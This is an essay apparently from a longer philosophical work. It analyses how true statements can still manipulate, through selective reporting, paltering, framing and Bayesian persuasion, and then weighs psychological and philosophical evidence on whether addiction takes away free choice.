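Ben can mislead Mara by reporting one good trial of his tonic and leaving out nine bad ones. Suppose a useless tonic has a 10% chance of doing well in any one trial, by luck, while a tonic that works has an 80% chance. Mara starts out thinking Ben's tonic is as likely to work as not. If he ran only one trial and it went well, she should become about 89% confident that the tonic works. If she knew that he had run ten trials and would mention a good one if he had it, his report should make her only about 61% confident, because a useless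 tonic does well at least once in ten trials about 65% of the time. If she heard all ten results, nine of them bad, she should be almost certain that the tonic is useless.

Ben could truthfully say the same sentence about the favourable trial whether he ran one trial or ten. How much Mara can learn from it depends on how he came to report that trial, which he hides. He intends her to believe something he takes to be false, so he deceives her without lying. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a similar seller, who truthfully mentions "dozens of satisfied customers" of a pain medication although there is no evidence that it helps anyone.

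Leaving something out isn't always deceptive. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) distinguishes deceiving someone from keeping her in the dark, which leaves her ignorant but not necessarily mistaken. Cohen quotes Thomas Carson, who thinks withholding information can deceive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. Ben creates such an expectation when he offers a trial as evidence. If he had said nothing about trials, Mara would have known she had no evidence from them.

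### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses "paltering" to mean actively making true statements in order to mislead. It opens with Bill Clinton's answer to a television interviewer about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998: "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so his present-tense answer was true, but many viewers took him to mean that there had never been one.

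In one of their experiments, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The owners knew the buyer ran a residential development firm, and their instructions prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned a commercial development. Depending on the condition, the buyer truthfully said yes, falsely said the plan was residential, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each owner then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

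| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between paltering and lying were small enough to be due to chance. When the owners learned what the buyer had really planned, they rated honest buyers at about 6 out of 7 for honesty, palterers at 3 and liars at 2.3. The gap between palterers and liars was again not statistically significant.

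People who palter, or mislead others with true statements, judge it to be more ethical than the people they mislead do. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some could either tell the truth or lie, and 55% lied. Others could either tell the truth or palter by saying that the car had started easily in freezing weather the week before, and 71% paltered. They did so even though paltering gave them only a 60% chance of a one-dollar bonus, while lying gave the first group an 80% chance. In a later experiment, participants who took the seller's side rated the ethics of a similar palter at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 2.5 among those who took the buyer's side.

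Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors, committed misconduct in other research, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected this paper's data, three of the four other co-authors say Gino was involved in collecting data only for a survey of executives and not for any of the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

If Ben's lie makes Mara less free because he intentionally gives her a false belief about what she is choosing, paltering should make its target less free too. This holds even though the landowners drew the false conclusion themselves, because the buyer chose the sentence to lead them to it, relying on the ordinary assumption that a reply to a question answers it. Unlike someone who is lied to, the listener may notice that the reply was evasive and ask again, but the results suggest that this protection is weak.

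Rogers and colleagues also found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question. This makes sense if control over the decision is what matters. By asking, the owner tries to decide for herself what she will find out, and a buyer who palters defeats that attempt while seeming to cooperate. A buyer who said "I'd rather not discuss our plans" would also keep her ignorant, but she would know she was missing something and could raise her price.

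### Two wordings of one fact

Framing means presenting the same information in one way rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that it has a 90% survival rate than when told that 10% of patients die. Both descriptions are true and complete, since anyone who knows one can work out the other.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor who uses this effect on Ms. Jackson, a ninety-year-old patient with at most six months to live. She demands an expensive treatment for a minor illness. The doctor thinks it would be wasted on her and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to upset her by saying so. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, knowing that she would still want it if he said that 90% survive. She decides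 it is too risky and "refuses" it.

Ms. Jackson's decision depends on a difference in wording that she would think irrelevant, and the doctor chose the wording to get that decision. Gorin concludes that he manipulates her. This seems right, even though the wording gives her no false belief about the treatment's risk and removes none of her options, since he was never going to treat her. She does wrongly think that the decision was hers to make, but Gorin's conclusion would still seem right if the treatment really had been available.

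People often defend framing as unavoidable, since a doctor has to mention survival or death, and if he mentions both, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies with the example of a man on a subway train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but this doesn't excuse bumping someone on purpose. The analogy leaves open how a doctor should choose his wording. He could give both figures and ask the patient to explain the risk back to him, which would at least show whether her choice depended on the phrasing.

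### The prosecutor's test

Selective reports and framing both exploit something the listener misses. But Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a speaker can steer even a perfectly rational listener who understands exactly what the speaker is doing.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor can't lie or hide results, but he decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose and sees all the results.

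If the prosecutor chose a perfect test, the judge would convict the guilty 30% and nobody else. He does better with a test that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns it for an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test as guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who tests as guilty is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

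This is the best he can do. A stricter test would give him fewer convictions. If the test returned "guilty" for any more innocent people, a "guilty" result would no longer bring the judge to even odds, and she would acquit everybody.

It helps to compare his test with what would happen if the judge got no evidence, got all of it, or believed a lie that every defendant was guilty:

| What the judge gets | Convicted, out of 100 | Innocent people convicted | Verdicts that are right | Verdicts she expects to be right |
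|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| The chosen test | 60 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A believed lie | 100 | 70 | 30% | 100% |

The prosecutor's test gives him a great deal of control, in Pettit's general sense of making the choice he wants more likely. Yet the judge's verdicts are no less accurate than they would have been without evidence. In every 100 cases, she stops acquitting 30 guilty people and starts convicting 30 innocent ones. She considers those errors equally bad, though the innocent people in prison would not. So one person can steer another without making her any worse at what she is trying to do, and the harm may fall on somebody else. With full disclosure, though, she would get 30 more verdicts right in every 100.

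The lie gives the prosecutor even more control, and it also misleads the judge about how much she knows. After a positive result from the chosen test, she knows the odds are only even, so she has a reason to look for more evidence. If she believes the lie, she is certain each time and sees no reason to look further.

If the prosecutor is honest, a rational judge's average confidence in guilt across the possible test results has to equal the 30% she started with. His test makes her 50% confident in 60% of cases and 0% confident in the rest, which averages 30%. But he can design the test so that her confidence reaches the level she needs to convict as often as possible. The lie avoids this limit because it raises her confidence from 30% to 100% in every case.

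He would win fewer convictions from a more demanding judge. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure, he would have to choose a test that flagged the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, and she would convict about 33 defendants out of 100.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply their theory to lobbyists who fund studies and sellers who offer free trials. If 30% of new tonics work and Mara buys any tonic with at least a 50% chance of working, the sellers can fund a trial that passes every good tonic and three-sevenths of the useless ones. Even if she knows exactly how lenient the trial is, she will buy the 60% of tonics that pass, half of which are useless. Nobody has misled her, but she depends on the sellers for her evidence. An independent laboratory would end that dependence, but the sellers could not end it by being more candid, since they have already told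 her everything they know.

### When free information can't hurt

The prosecutor's test leaves the judge no worse off, which reflects a general result. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can always expect to do at least as well by looking at free information before deciding as by ignoring it. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

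The reasoning is fairly simple. Suppose that without looking, the judge's best policy is to acquit. After looking, she can still acquit whatever the result, and then she does exactly as well on average as before. If some result makes convicting the better choice, she can switch in that case and do better. In symbols, let P(e) be the probability of result e and U(a|e) the expected success of act a given that result. She can expect:

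- without looking, the largest value of Σ P(e) × U(a|e) that any single act a can give her;
- after looking, Σ P(e) × the largest value of U(a|e), because she can choose a different act for each e.

The judge's expected payoff can't be lower with the test than without it, and it is higher if some result would make convicting better than acquitting, her original choice. The prosecutor designs the test so that no result does this. A positive result only makes convicting as good as acquitting, so the judge gains nothing.

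Good's theorem assumes that the person chooses whatever has the highest expected success by her own estimate, and that she revises her probabilities correctly when she learns something. It also assumes that getting the information takes no money, time or effort, and that learning it doesn't change the facts on which her success depends. Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem is about what she can expect on average, so a true report can still mislead her on a particular occasion.

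Real people often fail to meet these conditions. Mara would have to consider both how likely a favourable trial is if the tonic works and how likely Ben is to tell her about one. If she treats the trial he picked as the only one, she misunderstands her evidence. The theorem then doesn't apply, and she may buy a useless tonic that she would otherwise not have bought. Similarly, if the judge wrongly thought the prosecutor's test was reliable, he could use one that always returned "guilty", and she would do as badly as if she had believed the lie.

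The theorem doesn't apply to Ms. Jackson either, but for a different reason. She responds differently to two statements that give her the same information. The nine hundred pages of laboratory records that Ben might hand to Mara aren't free information if she has to spend an hour on them. And if reading a list of side effects makes a patient feel some of them, the information has changed the outcome it describes.

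Good's result may also not apply to some people who reason carefully. Mara might be unable to put a single number on the chance that the tonic works, and say only that it is between 20% and 60%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs like this, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

The theorem helps explain why truth has a better reputation than lies. A rational person who understands her source won't, on average, be worse off for listening. But the theorem doesn't establish who controls her decision. The judge meets all its conditions, and the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as full disclosure would have given him.

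### Frightening pictures

Some true information also works on people's feelings. In 2009 the US Congress required cigarette packets to carry one of nine written warnings, such as "Cigarettes cause cancer", with colour pictures of what smoking does to health. Sunstein lists frightening warnings like these among the cases that a definition of manipulation has to classify.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose its first nine pictures for cigarette warnings in 2011 and added a hotline number, 1-800-QUIT-NOW. Five tobacco companies, including R.J. Reynolds, sued, arguing that forcing them to display the government's message violated their right to free speech. In a brief, the companies said that smokers already knew the risks and that the FDA's own study had found no measurable effect on their knowledge. They said the agency had picked the pictures to make people feel "depressed," "discouraged,"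 or "afraid."

A federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the companies in an opinion by Judge Brown (2012). The government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures to prevent consumer deception, but the court held that these pictures and the hotline were attempts to "browbeat consumers into quitting". It also found that the FDA hadn't shown that the warnings would reduce smoking. The FDA (2012) asked for a rehearing, objecting that the court hadn't discussed five of the nine pictures and had wrongly treated people's understanding of the risks as unimportant unless smoking rates fell.

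When the FDA issued a second set of warnings in 2020, it said that its purpose was now to improve public understanding, not to reduce smoking. In 2024 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that the new warnings were factual and uncontroversial. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *RJ Reynolds Tobacco Company, et al. v. FDA, et al*, the court thought the government's interest in greater public understanding justified them.

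Even so, the warnings haven't taken effect. In 2025 a court in Georgia set the rule aside because the FDA had not disclosed important data when it asked for public comments. Willett's opinion for the Fifth Circuit in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (18 August 2026) upheld an order postponing the rule. Congress had listed nine warnings, and the FDA probably had no authority to require eleven. The government's appeal against the Georgia ruling was still pending. The cardiologist Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, wrote in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026) that a court had rejected the warnings "again", but the grounds were quite different from those of 2012, and neither of the orders now blocking the warnings includes a finding that they browbeat anyone.

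These cases are about the companies' freedom of speech, not the freedom of smokers, who could still buy cigarettes under either rule. The warnings are open about what the government wants, but an open influence can still be manipulative. Cohen describes a mother who dislikes a trivial decision her daughter has made and makes her feel guilty about it by recalling how hard it was to raise her. This works even though the daughter clearly sees what her mother is doing.

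Feelings and information are not always separate, which weakens the companies' argument. Someone can know that smoking causes cancer but give the danger little weight when she buys cigarettes. A picture of a tumour may help her take in what she already knows, and her fear is then a response to the thing she is deciding about. In one of Gorin's examples, by contrast, officials frighten the public before proposing a security law that will mainly increase their own power. The fear makes people give too much weight to safety, so they judge the law badly.

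Even an accurate picture can mislead if it shows a rare injury and viewers take it to be typical. A fair warning would therefore need to show reasonably common harms or indicate how common the harms shown are. If smokers already overestimated a risk, making them more afraid of it would make their beliefs about it less accurate.

### Nudges, and a stricter test for informing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the idea of a nudge, a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately adds to a decision to help people choose better. Some nudges only provide information or make it easier to understand. Choosing which information to provide still influences people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. For example, nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health when they would otherwise have thought about taste.

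A nutrition label seems compatible with respecting shoppers' choices, because a shopper who cares only about taste can ignore it, while one who cares about her health learns something useful. It would be different if the label on a sugary breakfast cereal listed the fat and left out the sugar. The health-conscious shopper would then be pursuing her own goal with information that someone had selected to thwart it.

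People can also be nudged without being told anything. Cohen imagines a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. The company makes no false statement, but a customer who learned why the pills were blue would have no reason to prefer them. Some influences still work after they are explained. Cohen cites evidence that placebo pills can help patients who have been told they are placebos, so a doctor can use this effect openly if the patient agrees to try one.

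Gorin also describes a severely depressed patient who can't bring himself to make the decision his considered judgement supports. His doctor words the options so that the patient makes it. This serves the patient's values better than a neutral presentation would, and it may be justified. But the doctor has still used the wording to produce the decision, and it would be better if the patient had given permission in advance.

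These cases suggest a stricter test for informing someone than whether every sentence was true. Ben informs Mara if what he says meets two conditions. First, it moves her because it tells her something relevant to her own aims. Second, as far as he can tell, it would still move her if she knew how he chose what to tell her and what else he knows that matters to those aims. His honest demonstration passes. The favourable trial fails because knowing about the other nine would change her mind. A palter fails too. The doctor's "10% don't survive" fails because Ms. Jackson would have wanted the treatment if she had thought about the 90% who do. A frightening picture passes if it helps a smoker appreciate a real and reasonably common danger, but fails if it works only by upsetting her.

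The test doesn't require Ben to volunteer everything. If he openly declines to say how his tonic compares with the pharmacy's medicine, he leaves Mara uninformed on that point without pretending otherwise. The prosecutor also passes the test, because he tells the judge everything he knows. The objection to him is that he alone decides what evidence is gathered.

A harder case is Gorin's example of James, who will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation even though James uses only good arguments. James fails the test if he thinks life can be worth living without God but keeps his reasons to himself, because they might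 have changed what Jacques did. He passes if he sincerely agrees with Jacques on every point and has nothing to add. In that case he still acts appallingly, because he wants his cousin dead and helps bring it about, but it is much less clear that he makes Jacques less free.

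## How far addiction takes away choice

Ben's lie and his selective report work only while Mara is missing information, but a craving can persist even after she has it. If she discovers that Ben laced the tonic, she may decide she would be better off without it and still buy another bottle next week. Whether she buys it freely depends on how the craving affects her ability to choose, which psychologists and philosophers both disagree about among themselves.

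### "Wanting" and liking

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. But cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are often mild, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, as Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out. These two psychologists proposed a different explanation in 1993, which combines three claims:

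- In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to things they associate with it.
- This sensitisation can last for years after they stop.
- The system produces the motivation to pursue a reward, but not the pleasure of getting it.

The motivation therefore grows, while the pleasure may stay the same or fade. Robinson and Berridge call this motivation "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from liking and from ordinary desires, which usually involve thinking that something would be good to have. The sight of a bottle or a vivid mental image can trigger "wanting". It comes in bursts and depends heavily on the setting. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight until landing approaches.

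Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. They never sought food or drink, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put something sweet in their mouths. In a ten-year study of human drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

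"Wanting" a drug can also influence what someone does even when she doesn't believe that the drug does anything for her. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often. However, choosing between two apparently worthless buttons has much lower stakes than breaking a promise to one's children, and the experiment doesn't show that unnoticed "wanting" could overcome a considered refusal.

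### Rats that went back to be shocked

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) report a more dramatic separation in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They altered cells in the central amygdala of rats so that laser light would activate those cells, and put each rat in a chamber with an electrified rod. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, whose cells didn't respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could.

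The stimulated rats kept going back to the rod. They touched it and got a shock about five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time, just as the control rats did, so the shocks evidently still hurt. Many also chewed the rod. When the experimenters put up a barrier, all five rats they tested repeatedly climbed over it to reach the rod.

The rats showed no such attraction to a nearly identical rod that gave the same stimulation without the shocks, which suggests they weren't simply putting up with the shocks to get something pleasant. According to *Wanting what hurts*, a follow-up study, rats drawn to the shock rod did not work to get the laser alone, so the shocks seem to have helped create the attraction. When Warlow and colleagues turned the laser off, most of the rats lost much of their interest in the shock rod and began to treat it as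 a threat.

This shows that an animal can pursue something that only hurts it. But the laser acted during the pursuit, whereas sensitisation in human addicts is supposed to be a lasting change. The rats also had no considered view of the rod to act against. Robinson and Berridge present the result as a proof of principle and suggest that people may "want" something they don't like at all only in a few extreme cases of addiction.

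### Soldiers who stopped

The best-known evidence against irresistible craving comes from American soldiers. In 1971, amid reports that many servicemen in Vietnam were addicted to heroin, the White House commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to them. She and her colleagues took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who had returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates. They interviewed 95% of these men 8–12 months after their return and tested the urine of nearly all of them. Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, summarise the results for the random sample:

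| | Share of all the men |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had opiate withdrawal symptoms there for two days or more | about 20% |
| Used heroin at all after returning | 10% |
| Became addicted again in the first 8–12 months | just under 1% |
| Were addicted at some point in the first three years | 5% |

These percentages cover all the veterans, not just those who had been addicted. Even so, at most about one in twenty of the men who had withdrawal symptoms in Vietnam became addicted again in the first year. More than 90% of patients treated for heroin addiction in the United States at the time used heroin again within a year.

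The study can't show how strong the men's cravings were, because so much else changed when they went home. In Vietnam, a day's supply of nearly pure heroin cost about $6, and most users smoked it. In America, a $20 bag was about 10% pure, so injecting was the most efficient way to use it. The men said they stayed away from heroin mainly because they feared addiction, illness, arrest and the disapproval of family and friends. Many had also switched drugs. At the three-year follow-up, more than a third of the veterans had serious trouble with alcohol. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other American patients.

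Even allowing for these limitations, dependence hadn't made the men unable to act on their reasons for not using heroin, which most of them could easily get. Robinson and Berridge can accept this, since they think that many heavy drug users never become strongly sensitised, and that "wanting" is weaker away from the places where someone used to take the drug.

### Drugs or money

Laboratory experiments can control what people give up when they choose a drug. In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart et al., 2000), six experienced cocaine smokers lived in a research unit and chose repeatedly between a dose of cocaine and a $5 voucher. They chose cocaine more often when the dose was larger, and less often when they could exchange the voucher for money instead of merchandise.

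*Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans* (Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues, 2012), a later study from the neuroscientist Carl Hart's group, tested 13 men who used methamphetamine about nine days a month. Each man was given a sample dose of methamphetamine, the similar drug d-amphetamine or a placebo, along with a sum of money. The next day he had ten chances to earn either a tenth of the dose or a tenth of the money by pressing a mouse button. The seven men who could earn up to $5 in a session chose the drug 41% of the time, while the six who could earn up to $20 chose it 17% of the time.

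Only three of the 13 men were dependent on methamphetamine, and none wanted treatment. A man who took the money could also spend it on methamphetamine that evening. Being able to buy drugs with money might also help explain why the cocaine smokers preferred it to merchandise. And if cravings depend on setting, a hospital laboratory may be an unusually easy place to resist them. The experiments show that many users weigh a dose against other things they want, but not how a severely addicted person will behave at home.

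Responding to prices doesn't prove that someone is free either, since animals also respond to how much work a drug takes to get. Three hungry monkeys in a study described by Higgins (1999), in *Applying Behavioral Economics to the Challenge of Reducing Cocaine Abuse*, chose cocaine over food almost every time when it took little work to get. When an infusion of cocaine took 480 or 960 lever presses and food took only 30, they mostly chose food. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, 24 rats that had come to prefer a cocaine lever quickly switched when another lever delivered saccharin. Changing the doses or the effort required can reverse such preferences, according to *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*. These animals' choices depend heavily on what else is available, so how a rat behaves with only a cocaine lever is a poor guide to how it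 would behave with alternatives.

### Paying people to abstain

Trials of voucher treatment, also called contingency management, involve people who are dependent and want help. The psychologist Stephen Higgins and his colleagues reported one of the first in *Incentives improve outcome in outpatient behavioral treatment of cocaine dependence* (1994). They randomly assigned 40 cocaine-dependent adults to 24 weeks of behavioural treatment with or without vouchers. For the first 12 weeks, patients in the voucher group earned points towards retail goods each time a urine test showed no cocaine.

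Higgins and his colleagues reported that 75% of patients in the voucher group completed the 24 weeks, compared with 40% of the others, and that their periods of continuous abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0. By 1999 Higgins knew of 13 controlled trials of incentives for avoiding cocaine, 11 of which showed a significant benefit. The design of the incentive matters. In *Schedule of voucher delivery influences initiation of cocaine abstinence*, Kirby, Marlowe and colleagues compared counselling with and without vouchers in 90 patients. The vouchers started at a low value and grew as patients progressed, and they made no difference.

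More than 100 trials now show that such rewards reduce stimulant use, according to Coughlin and Lin (2025) in *Contingency Management Saves Lives*. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, a report on a Canadian trial, cites a recent meta-analysis that found patients more likely to be abstinent a year after voucher treatment than after other treatments. This finding counts against the common worry that patients will relapse once the rewards stop.

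Coughlin and Lin also studied deaths among American veterans with stimulant disorders. According to NEJM Clinician, they compared 1,481 patients who started voucher treatment between July 2018 and December 2020 with 1,481 similar patients who didn't. Those who started it were 41% less likely to die. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and veterans who enrol may already be healthier or more determined in ways that matching can't account for.

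Even a perfect trial measures average effects. Some patients in almost every voucher group keep using drugs, and a trial can't show whether they were unable to stop or preferred not to. It also doesn't show that the patients who stopped could have done so without vouchers.

### How many people recover

Estimates of recovery depend on whom researchers count. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a large American household survey that half of the people who became dependent on cocaine had recovered about five years later. The figure was about six years for cannabis, 14 for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. A meta-analysis by Marie-Josée Fleury and colleagues (2016) had less encouraging results, with between 35% and 54% of people in remission after an average of 17 years.

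Household surveys miss people who have died or are in prison, and they rely on memory. Studies that recruit from clinics or prisons include too many of the hardest cases, because people who quit at 28 without help never appear in them. *33 Year Follow up of Narcotics Addicts* (2001), which traced a group of Californian heroin users, calls heroin addiction a persistent, long-term affliction "for many", with severe consequences, including early death.

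Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop, while a minority alternate between abstinence and relapse for decades. But a high recovery rate doesn't show that those who recovered could have stopped sooner, just as most fevers pass without patients being able to end them at will.

### Resisting once and resisting every time

Robinson and Berridge accept that addiction isn't compulsion in Aristotle's sense, since addicts can sometimes resist. They propose a different kind, motivational compulsion, which "distorts the mechanisms of choice" and responds to rewards and punishments but eventually prevails. A starving person might likewise refuse food several times and still find it almost impossible to keep refusing.

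Suppose Mara has one strong craving a day and a 99% chance of resisting each one. Her chance of getting through 100 days without giving in is about 37%, and her chance of getting through a year is less than 3%. Yet if an experimenter offered her money to refuse the tonic on any particular day, she would almost certainly refuse it. Real cravings vary in strength and may weaken with time, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show that evidence about single choices doesn't settle whether someone can stop for good.

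A patient whose cocaine use is ruining his marriage and his health already has much better reasons to stop than a voucher. If the voucher gets him to stop when those reasons didn't, he can clearly refrain, but some of his reasons don't move him as much as they should. The voucher is certain and comes soon, whereas his health will improve gradually, and one more dose may make no noticeable difference to it.

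### Frankfurt's addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that even if a craving is irresistible, there is more to understand about an addict's freedom, because people have desires about their own desires. His *unwilling addict* wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When the craving moves him to take the drug instead, Frankfurt considers him a helpless bystander to what he does.

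The *willing addict* has the same craving and is delighted with it. If it began to fade, he would try to restore it. Frankfurt says this man's will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he approved. But he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt also describes a *wanton*, who follows his strongest desire and doesn't care which one that is.

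Two people can therefore have equally strong cravings and differ in whether they act against their own will. This explains why Mara's craving for the laced tonic seems worse if she hates it. But it is less clear why her attitude towards the craving should decide whether she acts against her will. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only another desire. He thought it mattered more whether a person acts on what she values. An addict might wish his craving away only because he is tired of being nagged, which would hardly show that the craving wasn't really his.

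In *Disordered Appetites* (1999), Watson questioned the idea that desire overpowers an addict. If a stronger man pushes someone through a door, the victim can push back with all his strength and still fail. Someone who gives in to a craving isn't defeated in quite this way, because he stops resisting and reaches for the glass himself. Watson therefore thought it more accurate to say that the craving seduces him. This makes it hard to tell an irresistible desire from one that a person didn't resist.

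Watson described addictions as acquired appetites that, like hunger, direct a person's attention and make it unpleasant to go without. A man who can't stop thinking about a drink may be unable to concentrate on his reasons for refusing it. Watson's account fits Robinson and Berridge's evidence that drug cues capture addicted people's attention. It also suggests that a craving can weaken someone's control even if she never fails while trying her hardest to refuse.

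### Whether the addict changes her mind

Neil Levy thinks that addicts usually do what they judge best at the time, but that their judgement keeps shifting. In *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006), he draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie's finding that people and animals discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gradually over longer ones, so that their preferences can reverse as a reward approaches.

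Suppose Mara divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it. A dose of the laced tonic is worth 6 to her, and the clear head she will have two days later if she skips it is worth 10. Five days before the dose, the tonic is worth 6/6, or 1, and the clear head is worth 10/8, or 1.25, so she resolves to abstain. When the bottle is in front of her, the tonic is worth 6 and the clear head is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3. She drinks it, and the next morning she resolves to abstain again.

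On Levy's view, Mara has autonomy at the moment she drinks but lacks it over time, because she can't stick to her decisions and so can't build a life around them. This explains why paying people promptly for each clean urine test works better than warning them about old age. But some addicts say they think a dose is a mistake even while taking it, and the experiment with the two worthless buttons suggests that someone can act on "wanting" without judging the drug to be good. Levy can reply that such people have briefly changed their minds without admitting it, though that would be hard to test.

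Richard Holton and Kent Berridge argue in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013) that addiction lies between compulsion and ordinary choice. Most desires respond to what we learn. Someone who discovers that a dish contains something she detests normally stops wanting it. An addict's "wanting" persists even when she believes that the drug will bring her little pleasure and a lot of harm. But she can still use self-control to resist it. Incentives work by giving her a reason to make that effort, and she is more likely to fail when cravings are frequent or she is tired.

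One of Higgins's experiments shows how a person's self-control might vary in this way from one evening to another. Occasional cocaine users chose between cocaine and money, and usually took less cocaine when they were offered more money. Alcohol made them choose cocaine more often, especially when the sum offered was large.

Holton and Levy also cited experiments that seemed to show that self-control weakens with use, as a muscle does. When 23 laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. This casts doubt on the comparison with a muscle, but not on the idea that resisting takes effort. Of the views discussed, Holton and Berridge's fits the evidence best because it can explain both why a small voucher helps and why an addict with excellent reasons to stop may need one.

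### Pickard on identity and denial

The philosopher Hanna Pickard is more sceptical of compulsion. She asks why people keep using drugs when it does them so much harm, and thinks there are several answers. Some people use drugs to relieve misery and see little to gain from stopping. For others, Pickard (2026) explains in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, being an addict has become part of who they are. Their friends, daily routine and sense of themselves may depend on drug use, so recovery could leave them without an identity.

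Pickard supports this with an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Half called themselves ex-smokers. Six months later, half of them were still not smoking, while everyone who had answered "smoker" had started again. Calling oneself an ex-smoker may help a person quit, but the people who did so may already have been less dependent or had good reason to be more confident. Pickard says larger studies have had similar results, but describes the research as preliminary.

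Another of her answers makes addiction more like deception. In *Denial in Addiction* (2016), she argues that it is less puzzling that people ignore the harm drugs do them if they don't fully know about it. To act on the harm, a drinker has to realise that his drinking is causing his debts and his failing liver. He may have a strong motive to blame his employer or bad luck instead. In the new book she mentions that addicts may hide some of the harm from themselves to protect their identity.

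A person in denial acts on a false belief that nobody else gave her. If Mara blames stress for her poor sleep when the drug in the tonic is causing it, she is as mistaken as if Ben had told her stress was the cause. Explaining the real cause might help her, as it would help the victim of a lie, but she may resist the explanation because she wants to keep drinking the tonic. Denial can't explain every case of addiction, since many addicts know what their drug is doing to them and seek treatment for that reason.

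### Consenting to heroin

Some doctors prescribe heroin to addicts for whom other treatments have failed. Patients must consent before joining a trial of this treatment. In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), Louis Charland argued that researchers shouldn't presume that heroin addicts are competent to consent. If addiction means being unable to resist the desire for heroin, an addict who is offered it for free can't really say no. Charland also worried that addiction may have altered the values addicts use to judge the offer.

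Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu (2006) replied that addictive desires are strong but otherwise ordinary appetites, and that addicts can consent as other people do. The evidence from Vietnam and from voucher trials supports their view over the claim that no addict can refuse drugs. But it doesn't show that every candidate for prescribed heroin can refuse, because these candidates have probably tried to stop and failed.

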